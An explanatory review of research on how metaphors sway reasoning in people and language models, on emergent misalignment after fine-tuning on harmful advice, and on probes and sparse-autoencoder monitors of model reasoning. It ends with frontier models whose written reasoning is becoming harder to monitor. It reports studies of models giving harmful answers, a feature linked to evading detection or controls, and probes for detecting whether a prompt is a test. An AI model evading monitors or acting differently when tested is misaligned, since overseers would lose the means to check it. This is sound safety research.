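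Students who had read about a beast suggested enforcement 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who had read about a virus. The effect size (Cohen's w) is about 0.18, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. When the researchers asked for the most influential part of the report, most students chose the statistics, and only 3 per cent underlined the metaphor.

Four online experiments then tested when the effect occurs. The figures are the percentages of people who favoured enforcement, or who wanted to investigate the police or prisons before deciding:

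| Where the word "beast" or "virus" appeared | Measure | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the report | Suggestion | 71 | 54 |
| A separate task, before a report without the word | Suggestion | 64 | 65 |
| First sentence of the report | Investigation | 40 | 22 |
| Last sentence of the report | Investigation | 31 | 36 |

Asking people for a synonym for "beast" or "virus" in a separate task had no effect, so the word alone doesn't seem to be enough. The last row suggests that the metaphor has to come early, where it can affect how people understand the rest of the report. For example, the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened" fits both an animal attack and an infection.

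In the 2013 experiments, people chose from a list of policies. Enforcement was the first choice of 42 per cent of those who had read about a beast and 31 per cent of those who had read about a virus. Only about half remembered the metaphor afterwards, but remembering it made no difference to how often their first choice matched it (54 per cent of cases if they remembered and 56 per cent if they had forgotten). People's explanations can therefore leave out a cue that influenced them, much as a model's chain of thought can leave out a hint.

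### The failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment four times, once in Dutch, and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a neutral version that called crime "a problem", and versions without the later phrases that could support either metaphor. Their main score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement policies among a person's top two choices. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version.

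Two of the experiments asked for people's preferences before they read the report as well as after. The report moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read, from 1.16 to 1.44 in one experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the other. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a small effect of the metaphor, since each had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the result depended on how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. In 2011, people had rated this option 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), so both teams counted it as enforcement. New raters in 2014 gave it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. When they counted neighbourhood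 watch as enforcement, the virus metaphor appeared to increase support for enforcement. When they counted it as reform, 34.0 per cent of people chose enforcement after reading about a beast and 29.6 per cent after reading about a virus.

The new coding is reasonable, but the direction of the effect depends on how one classifies a single option, which is worrying. The difference of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 3 points. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found it statistically significant in a model that included factors such as age and politics. However, an automatic search chose those factors, and such searches tend to make results look more certain than they are.

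Another, cleaner test gave 521 people only two options, police patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read about crime as a beast and 53.4 per cent of those who read about it as a virus. The effect size w was 0.09, about half the original. The metaphor probably influences people, but only slightly. Detecting the difference takes hundreds of people because each person reads just one version, whereas a language model can answer both versions independently.

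### Testing language models

*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the beast and virus metaphors. In its illustration, a language model recommends harsher policies when given the beast metaphor and more constructive ones when given the virus metaphor, but the paper reports no rates for this effect.

There is better evidence for other kinds of wording. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) changed politically loaded terms without changing the substance of each question, and the models' answers consistently moved towards the position associated with the terms. In a second test, political assumptions built into the question shifted the answers of all seven models, both in free text and in multiple choice. However, loaded terms also reveal something about the person asking, so a model might be agreeing with the user.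 That is closer to following an expert's hint than to reasoning within a frame.

Another problem is that models may have read about famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B on gain-loss framing, which describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses. The results could not rule out that the model had learned the expected result of framing experiments and acted accordingly. The crime report from Addison has been in print since 2011, so a test on language models should use new topics and new metaphors.

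### Metaphor tests and surface cues

A model must understand a metaphor to some degree to reason from it, and tests of understanding may reward surface cues. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven models on natural language inference with metaphors. One question is whether "Her mind is a steel trap" entails that she remembers everything. The researchers also had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally.

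If metaphors were the main difficulty, the literal versions should have been easier. For the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, they were harder in all five datasets. The edit distance in this table is the number of characters one must change to turn the premise into the hypothesis, so a low number means that the two sentences look alike:

| Dataset | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edit distance, metaphorical | Edit distance, literal |
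|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27 | 36 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphors do. The first two rows fit this conclusion well. Meta4XNLI, the only dataset of naturally occurring text, does not, because it has by far the largest edit distance and still the third-highest accuracy.

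Some of the literal versions were faulty too. For example, Command R+ rewrote a premise that called a woman Chanel's "muse" to say that she "worked as a model". The new premise no longer entails that she was Chanel's muse, but the researchers kept the old label and counted the model's correct answer as an error.

The results also don't show that the model used the overlap heuristic from HANS, which treats shared words as a sign of entailment. One premise was "And they felt it rising, rising", and the hypothesis replaced "it" with "the carpet". Qwen correctly answered that the premise did not entail the hypothesis, although nearly all the words were the same. When the premise became "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height", Qwen wrongly answered that it did. A model that followed the overlap heuristic would have erred on the first pair instead. Questions with more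 overlap may be easier, but that doesn't identify the rule the model uses.

### Poetry before harmful training

Hu and colleagues mainly study metaphors in training data rather than in prompts. When developers fine-tune a model on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, it may start to give harmful answers in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Hu and colleagues suspected that metaphors help harmful behaviour spread because metaphors connect different domains. For example, "bypass" literally means going around a physical obstacle. When bad medical advice uses the word as a metaphor, a model might learn something about evading controls that also applies to computer security.

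In the first experiment, they continued the training of two models on 42,700 poems, then fine-tuned them on harmful advice. Qwen3-32B received medical advice and DeepSeek-R1-8B legal advice. Comparison models received the harmful advice without the poems. A language model graded the answers to questions from other areas on a five-point scale of harm, and the researchers counted the top two grades as misaligned. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

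| Model | Questions | Without poetry | With poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 13.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 7.0 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Medical | 24.4 | 33.8 |

The increases are large, but poems differ from other text in many ways besides their metaphors. The comparison models also had no extra training before the harmful advice. Training on 42,700 recipes might have weakened the models' earlier safety training too.

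Hu and colleagues partly address this by training DeepSeek on the same poems with the metaphors masked. Misaligned answers on security questions then came to 12.9 per cent, between the 7.0 per cent without poetry and the 16.4 per cent with full poetry. The share of the poetry effect that disappears with the metaphors is

(16.4 − 12.9) / (16.4 − 7.0) ≈ 0.37

On medical questions, where masked poetry gave 28.5 per cent, the share is 0.56. By this measure, metaphors account for about a third to just over half of the effect.

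These shares are very uncertain. With about 300 questions in each area, the 3.5-point difference on security has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The study also didn't test the poems with random words masked, so some of the reduction may come from damaging the text. But the masking missed many metaphors, which would make their share look too small.

### Masking metaphors in the harmful data

The next experiment has the control that the poetry test lacks. Hu and colleagues took 19,000 harmful medical answers and masked 49,772 metaphors in them. For comparison, they masked the same number of tokens at random. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each version. These are again the percentages of misaligned answers:

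| Model | Questions | Random words masked | Metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 18.3 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 37.0 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Legal | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8 | 46.0 |

The 18.3-point difference on security is more than five times its standard error, so sampling of the questions can't explain it. The effect on legal questions is also fairly clear. The differences for DeepSeek are all in the same direction, but each could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to metaphors. A comparison of Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B gives some support for this, because the smaller model's gap on legal questions was only 2.6 points.

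The researchers checked the grader by rating 100 pieces of reasoning from each version themselves, and their ratings make the main result more convincing. They put 66 from the random-mask version in the top two grades of harm, compared with 37 from the metaphor-mask version. The grader put 54 and 42 of the same samples in those grades, so it seems to have understated the difference.

It is less clear that metaphor is the reason. Hu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B itself to find the metaphors. On a standard test, only 49 per cent of the words it marked were metaphorical, and it found only 45 per cent of the metaphors. About half of the masked words may therefore have been literal words that the model picked for some other reason, while the random masking used for comparison often falls on words such as "the" and "of". Masking "bypass" also removes the idea of evasion, and that idea could help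 harmful behaviour spread whether or not the word is a metaphor. A better control would mask literal words that matter equally to the advice.

Metaphors also seemed to help when the researchers retrained a misaligned model to behave well. After ten good examples, 24.5 per cent of the model's answers received the worst grade if the metaphors in the examples were masked, compared with 16.5 per cent if the masks were random. With 100 examples, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points. If this holds up, metaphors may help a model generalise both good and harmful behaviour from its training data.

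In a further test, Hu and colleagues changed a metaphor in good examples they had put in the prompt. Replacing "journey" with "a voyage across the Pacific" in fitness advice raised the share of answers in the worst grade from 20 to 40 per cent. Replacing the body's "warning system" with a "dashboard check engine light" lowered it from 40 to 20 per cent. They say metaphors can systematically steer the outcome, but they don't give the number of questions, and such round percentages could come from only a few.

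### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

To see what changed inside Qwen3-32B, Hu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another researcher had trained for this model. They followed a method called model diffing:

1. They ran the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same security questions, and recorded the activation of each SAE feature in both.
2. They calculated the change in each feature's activation, Δa = a_after − a_before, and looked for features that changed and that affected misaligned behaviour.
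3. They called a feature global if it went with misaligned answers both in medicine and in other areas, and local if it did so only in medicine. A third group had to do with style.
4. They compared the changes after metaphor masking with those after random masking.

Suppose a feature has an average activation of 0.2 in the original model, 0.9 after fine-tuning with random masks and 0.5 after fine-tuning with metaphors masked. Then Δa, the change from the original model, is 0.7 with random masks and 0.3 with metaphors masked. Hu and colleagues found this kind of reduction for the global features. For the local and stylistic features, Δa was about the same with metaphors masked as with random masks, or larger.

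This fits their idea that metaphors help harmful behaviour spread, but it could also just reflect the difference in behaviour. The model trained with metaphors masked gave fewer harmful answers outside medicine, so features that go with such answers should change less, whatever caused the drop.

The steering results are also mixed. Increasing a feature labelled "evasion of detection or controls" made the original model's answers more harmful, but reducing it did not significantly improve the misaligned models, so they don't seem to depend on it.

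Some other global features have labels such as "safety / best-practices" and "high-stakes / critical stuff". If the labels are right, these features may respond to the topic of a question at least as much as to anything wrong with the model.

### A detector of harmful answers

Hu and colleagues then used these features to predict, before the model answers, whether its answer will be misaligned. Their detector is a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, but its inputs are the activations of 10, 25 or 50 selected features instead of the whole activation vector. They trained it on 100 questions and tested it on another 100, half of which led to misaligned answers, so guessing would be right half of the time.

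| Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Standard error of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.043 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.040 |

The standard errors are √(p(1 − p)/n), with n = 100. For 50 features, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.72 to 0.88, so the detector clearly does better than guessing. But it gets only five more questions right than the version with 10 features, which could be luck. The gap between training and test accuracy doubles as the number of features grows, a sign of overfitting that isn't surprising with 50 weights and 100 training questions. If the researchers chose the features using some of the test questions, the test accuracy would be too high.

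The paper calls this high accuracy, but reports no simpler baseline for the detector. An obvious one would be a classifier that uses only the words of the question. Some questions are much more likely than others to lead a misaligned model to a harmful answer, and features for safety advice or high stakes could help the detector recognise them. In the physics experiments, a probe lost most of its apparent advantage once Mishra and colleagues compared it with such signals.

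Even a much better detector of this kind would predict harmful answers, not reliance on a metaphor, because its labels come from the grader's judgement of harm and the questions don't need to contain a metaphor. The detector is linked to metaphors indirectly, since it uses the kind of features whose activations changed when metaphors were masked during training.

### What labels a metaphor monitor would need

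Activations can show whether a sentence is metaphorical. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, gave seven models pairs of simple sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". When they patched activations from one sentence into the other, the vector at the full stop strongly influenced whether the model called the sentence literal or metaphorical. To get a steering direction, they subtracted the average vector for literal sentences from the average for metaphorical ones.

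Steering along this direction also changed how the models explained words. Llama 3.1 8B normally explained "icy", when describing a pavement, as "extremely cold and slippery", but with steering it gave "extremely cold and unfriendly". At the strength that worked best overall, steering turned 26 to 52 per cent of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, depending on the model. It was less effective at turning metaphorical explanations into literal ones, doing so in 3 to 28 per cent of cases.

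A monitor based on this direction might detect the metaphor in the crime report, but it would raise the same alarm whether or not the metaphor affected the recommendation. To detect reliance, a probe must be trained on examples that all contain metaphors, only some of which affected the recommendation.

Paired prompts could provide them. Suppose a model has to choose between patrols and schools, and gives patrols a probability of 0.60 when crime is a beast and 0.50 when it is a problem. The effect of the beast is the change in log-odds:

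ln(0.60 / 0.40) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.41

If the probability is 0.50 in both versions, the effect is zero, and the prompt counts as a case where the model did not rely on the metaphor. The threshold between the two labels should be larger than the effect of harmless edits, such as renaming the city.

The experiments on people suggest other useful controls. Putting "beast" in an unrelated sentence would test whether the word alone is enough, and moving the metaphor to the end would test whether it affects how the model reads the rest. The prompts should also cover many topics, with some metaphors that appear only in the test set. Otherwise the probe could just learn to associate crime reports that mention a beast with the positive label.

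A change in the answer still doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. Someone who calls crime a virus may mean that it spreads from person to person, which is relevant information. DECOY uses a computer algebra program to certify that details in physics problems are irrelevant, but no such program can do this for a metaphor. A test can avoid this problem by including facts that settle the question. The crime report could say that Addison had tried extra patrols without success, and that after-school programmes had halved crime in the same districts. If a model recommends after-school programmes when crime is called a problem but patrols when it is called a beast, the metaphor has overridden the evidence.

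Editing the prompt can't remove the influence of metaphors in the training data, because that influence is already in the model's weights, so the comparison has to be between models. A question would count as positive if models trained with random masks usually gave a harmful answer to it and models trained with metaphors masked usually did not. This would require several training runs of each kind, since two models can differ on a single question by chance.

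## Probes that read something other than the reasoning in use

The easiest way to label prompts for a probe is by the dataset they come from. For example, every question from a logic test counts as deduction, so nobody has to find out how the model reasoned. But datasets also differ in vocabulary, length and layout, and a probe can learn to detect any of these instead of the type of reasoning.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

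Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a probe could tell three kinds of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from examples, and abduction chooses the best explanation for something observed. The researchers took 250 questions for each kind from a different dataset:

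| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Options per question | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 (logic) | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI (explaining two observations) | 2 | 91.2% |

A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, at layer 32 of 40, identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy in cross-validation. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the format of the questions explains the entire result, so it is not evidence that the model represents each kind of reasoning separately.

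### Subtracting the dataset subtracts the label

Their main evidence comes from removing format information by regression. They described each question by its dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response. A ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) then predicted the activation vector h from this description, and they kept only what it couldn't predict:

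r = h − ĥ

A new probe trained on these residuals was right about 33.5 per cent of the time, and guessing would score 33.3.

But accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the original probe had detected reasoning. Suppose one number in the activations measures how deductive the model's reasoning is. It is 10, 11 and 12 for three LogiQA questions and 1, 2 and 3 for three αNLI questions. The best prediction from the dataset alone is the dataset's average, which is 11 for LogiQA and 2 for αNLI. Subtracting it leaves −1, 0 and 1 for both datasets, so the number no longer separates the two kinds of reasoning, although it did so perfectly before.

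The same thing happens with whole vectors. The probes were logistic regressions, whose best weights are all zero when every class has the same average vector. Ridge regression's penalty leaves the averages slightly different, but the effect is usually small. Since every deductive question came from LogiQA and every LogiQA question counted as deductive, removing information about the dataset also removed information about whether a question was deductive.

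Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal. They suggest that future work remove only the number of options and the response length. Even this could remove too much, because response length may depend on how the model reasons.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried the probe on LogiQA and ARC alone, where every question has four options. It was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the remaining difference to vocabulary, syntax and subject matter, but a difference in reasoning would produce the same result.

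One of their figures looks wrong. They report that a classifier using only the number of options was right 33.3 per cent of the time, and say this confirms that the number is an easy cue. But 33.3 per cent is no better than guessing. Answering "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would get all 250 abductive and all 250 deductive questions right, for an overall accuracy of 66.7 per cent.

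The experiment shows that the probe could have relied on format, which is a good reason to distrust similar studies, but it doesn't show that the probe relied only on format.

### Written reasoning and random directions

Sahoo and colleagues also wrote a description of each kind of reasoning, turned the descriptions and the model's responses into vectors, and matched each response to the most similar description. The match agreed with the dataset's label in 42.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. They conclude that the model reasons in largely the same way on all three datasets.

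With 750 responses, the difference from chance is about five standard errors, so there is some relationship, although it might come from subject matter. The low agreement could also mean that the method is bad at recognising kinds of reasoning. Ruling this out would require testing the method on responses that people had already sorted.

In the other test, steering, the researchers subtracted the average vector for one kind of reasoning from the average for another, and added a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations while the model retried questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers, but 20 random directions of the same length corrected 31.7 per cent on average. Pushing the activations in almost any direction can change an answer, and some of the changes will be improvements, so the reasoning direction can't be credited with all of the corrections.

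To calculate the p-value, they counted the random directions that did at least as well as the chosen one. There were five, so

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

This is weak evidence that the direction has no effect. The test used at most 15 questions. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the chosen direction would have had to beat every random one to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting an answer is also different from changing the kind of reasoning that led to it.

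### Crossing format with the label

To separate format from the label, each label must occur in each format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes that are supposed to detect whether a prompt is testing the model or comes from ordinary use. Such probes usually learn from benchmark questions and casual chats, which look very different. Devbunova also collected casual prompts from a dialogue test and had a language model rewrite ordinary prompts as benchmark questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests:

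| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Ordinary use, casual format | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual chats only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Rewriting casual prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect on it, so layout seems to have mattered more than style.

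Devbunova's claim that the second probe learned the underlying concept is less certain, because the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. Although format no longer coincided with the label, the dataset still did. All the ordinary prompts, in both formats, came from one collection of chats, and all the casual tests came from one set of dialogues. The probe classified every casual test as a test, even though a single opening line from a dialogue gives a model little reason to think it is being tested.

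A better experiment on kinds of reasoning would therefore take examples of each kind from several datasets, use the same formats for all of them, and test the probe on a dataset not used to train it. Using regression to remove the dataset's effect would then be much safer. Suppose a number in the activations averages 12 for deduction and 10 for abduction in one dataset, and 4 and 2 in another. If each dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds, the dataset averages are 11 and 3. Subtracting these leaves 1 for deduction and −1 for abduction in both datasets, so the difference between the kinds remains.

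Even then, the label would describe the reasoning a question calls for, which might not be the reasoning the model uses. Suppose a model is told that the lawn stays dry whenever the sprinkler runs and that the sprinkler ran, and is then asked whether the lawn is wet. It will answer no if it applies the stated rule and yes if it relies on what sprinklers normally do. Researchers could label many questions of this form by the model's answers. The prompts would all look alike, and the labels would be better evidence of the reasoning the model used.

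### Reasoning features and words such as "wait"

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, but researchers need labelled texts to decide which features relate to reasoning. They often compare worked solutions with ordinary text and pick the features that are more active on the solutions. Worked solutions also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so the chosen features may respond to those phrases rather than to reasoning.

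In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features selected this way respond to the phrases. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly, then inserted a few of those words into web text.

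Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent responded strongly, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. These percentages may be somewhat high because the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and counted the one with the largest effect.

They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detected, write texts that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrase real reasoning in ways that should not activate it. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "We are given" or "The problem asks".

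This is good evidence that a feature shouldn't be called "reasoning" just because it is more active on worked solutions. But the test is strict, since a feature fails if it responds to both reasoning and a stock phrase. The test would be more convincing if a feature already known to track reasoning had passed it. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, so reasoning could still be spread across many.

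They offer a mathematical explanation for why SAEs might favour such phrases. Suppose that a reasoning text adds a fixed cue, such as "wait", along one direction and spreads the reasoning itself over many others. In a simplified SAE with perpendicular directions, the decoder's directions form the matrix W, and the activations z minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The solution reduces the size of each component of h by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ = 1 and the cue has size 3. The reasoning also has a total length of 3, but it is spread evenly over 100 directions, so each component is 0.3. The cue shrinks to 2.5, while every component of the reasoning becomes zero. This happens only if reasoning is spread out in this way, which is an assumption of the model.

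Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the features. They describe the effects as minimal changes or losses, but steering with one feature reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. Without a comparison to random directions of the same length, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because this feature matters or because any steering of that size would disrupt the model.

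A plain probe trained on the same texts could learn the same phrases, so using one wouldn't solve the problem. With an SAE feature, people can at least inspect the texts that activate it and notice the word "wait". But Ma and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so their study gives no reason to expect SAE features to make a better monitor than a plain probe.

### The car wash problem

A probe can also detect relevant information that the model doesn't use. The car wash problem, which spread on social media in February 2026, seems to be an example. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models, like the one in *Committed Before Reasoning*, recommended walking, although the car has to be there. In one response reproduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), the model describes the question as trickier than it sounds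 but still recommends walking.

Walking to places nearby is usually sensible, so a model that decides by distance takes a shortcut that fails when the car is needed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They made seven open models answer immediately and measured

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is close. A model that properly took the car into account would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. These are the results for three models:

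| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 500 m |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In all seven models, the scores for the car wash fell with distance much as those for the coffee shop did, but were lower. So the purpose of the trip had an effect, but usually not enough to outweigh a short distance. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

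A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model has considered the car. Li, Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 matched pairs of questions. Changing a word or two, such as "couch" to "lamp", removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the required action when the constraint applied, but also chose that action 18 per cent of the time when the constraint was absent.

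The same problem affects attempts to fix the error with a better prompt. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly in 20 trials with a bare prompt, but reached 85 per cent accuracy with a prompt that made it state the situation and task first. The model evidently had the necessary knowledge. But a separate test would be needed to check whether the prompt might also make it recommend driving when someone only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

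### Is the constraint represented?

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the constraint in the activations of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 100 scenarios based on an earlier benchmark, each with one version where the constraint applies and one where it doesn't. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished the two versions with 94.5 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 88.0 per cent in GPT-OSS.

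They conclude that the models know the constraint. But the probe's label marks which version of the prompt the model was given, and the two versions can differ in other ways. In one pair, a person needs to get their car washed before a road trip in one version and pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday in the other. Li, Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the benchmark's pairs and found only four that were closely matched. On average, the two versions differed in length by about ten words.

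The researchers kept all versions of a scenario in the same fold, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing scenarios. It could still have learned how the rewritten prompts typically differ from the originals. In GPT-OSS, its accuracy was already 87.5 per cent at layer 4, almost as high as at the best layer, so it may have relied heavily on wording. Training a classifier on the words of the prompts and testing the probe on the newer, closely matched pairs would both help show how much.

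### Does the model use it?

Li, Krishnan and Padman first tested whether the models used the information the probe detected. They correlated how far each activation vector extended in the probe's direction with how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the shortcut answer. At the probe's best layer, the correlation was 0.125 for Qwen and 0.224 for GPT-OSS, both below their threshold of 0.30. They interpret this to mean that the information was not passed on to the decision.

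Correct use of the constraint could also produce a low correlation. Suppose a model prefers driving by 3 nats when the car is needed, and walking by 3 nats when it isn't. Its preference for the correct answer is 3 nats in both cases, so that preference doesn't correlate with the probe's output. If the researchers combined both versions of the prompts, the test can't distinguish this model from one that ignores the constraint. Comparing the probe's output with the preference for driving would avoid the problem.

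The intervention is a stronger test. The researchers added a sentence to each scenario that stated the constraint openly, and recorded the vector at the last token. They then patched this vector into runs on the original prompts and on the versions without the constraint. The table shows the average preference for the correct answer, in nats:

| Model | Constraint | Before the patch | After the patch |
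|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Applies | 1.40 | 7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | Removed | 1.66 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Applies | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Removed | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The patch greatly strengthened Qwen's preference for the right answer when the constraint applied, and weakened it only slightly when it didn't. It had almost no effect on GPT-OSS. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that GPT-OSS represents the constraint but that its decision doesn't depend on it.

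However, the patch replaced the whole vector, not just the part along the probe's direction. In Qwen, the replacement vector came from layer 27 of 40, where it may already contain a preference for an answer, and from a prompt that stated the constraint. The result therefore shows that the stated constraint can affect Qwen's answer, but not whether Qwen used whatever the probe had found in the original prompt.

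The GPT-OSS result is harder to interpret because this model normally reasons before it answers. Its preference immediately after the prompt may have little to do with its eventual choice, and the small values before the patch are consistent with this. The information could also affect the answer through other tokens or layers, and the researchers acknowledge that patching several layers might work where patching one layer did not.

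A more direct test would be to remove the probe's direction from the original run and see whether the model became more likely to recommend walking. If removing random directions had the same effect, that would be evidence that the model didn't use the probe's direction. Patching only the probe's direction between closely matched prompts would test whether it can change the answer.

### Readable long before it matters

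Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, applied a test of this kind throughout training. The study used six Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters and are openly available with checkpoints from many stages of training. At eight checkpoints, Xun trained linear probes to predict the correct answer on four families of simple tasks. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the correct answer's score, defined as its logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

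By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the largest model, the answer score's AUROC rose from 0.524 at first to 0.909 at the final checkpoint.

To judge whether steering worked, Xun compared its effect e with the effects of random directions of the same length:

z = (e − average random effect) / standard deviation of random effects

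For example, if the effect is 0.010 and random directions average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.004, z is 2. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no better or worse than a random one. Of the other five, four early checkpoints had significant negative effects and one checkpoint had a significant positive effect. About two of the 48 would fall outside −2 to 2 by chance, so these five aren't strong evidence that the probe's direction differs from a random one.

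According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but in most of these tests they never became causal. Xun reports that other steering strengths also had no effect in these cases. A replication on two sizes of OLMo 2, another open model, gave similar but weaker results. However, the intervention tests only one direction in one layer, so the models may use the same information in a form the probe's direction doesn't capture.

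The tasks contrast answer formats, so a probe could also score well by recognising the format in the prompt before the model has learned to use it. That would explain how the probes could be nearly perfect when the models' answers were close to chance. Training probes on models with random weights, before step 1, would show how much of the score comes from the input alone, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't do.

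Xun concludes that the results support using probes as early-warning sensors, but not using the same directions for steering. However, such a sensor would only show that a cue is present, not that the model relies on it.

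## Reading activations in frontier models and coding agents

Most probes so far have read the activations of open models, because outsiders can't record those of closed models such as Claude. The companies that develop closed models can, and they have a growing reason to do so.

### Why developers want white-box monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but it now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says one reason is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

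The result for Mythos 5.2 concerns what the model can do without writing, not what it leaves out when it writes. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write honest working. But a chain of thought is better evidence when the model needs it to reach the answer, so a text monitor has less to rely on when the model needs it less often. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains are typically easier to monitor, and that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

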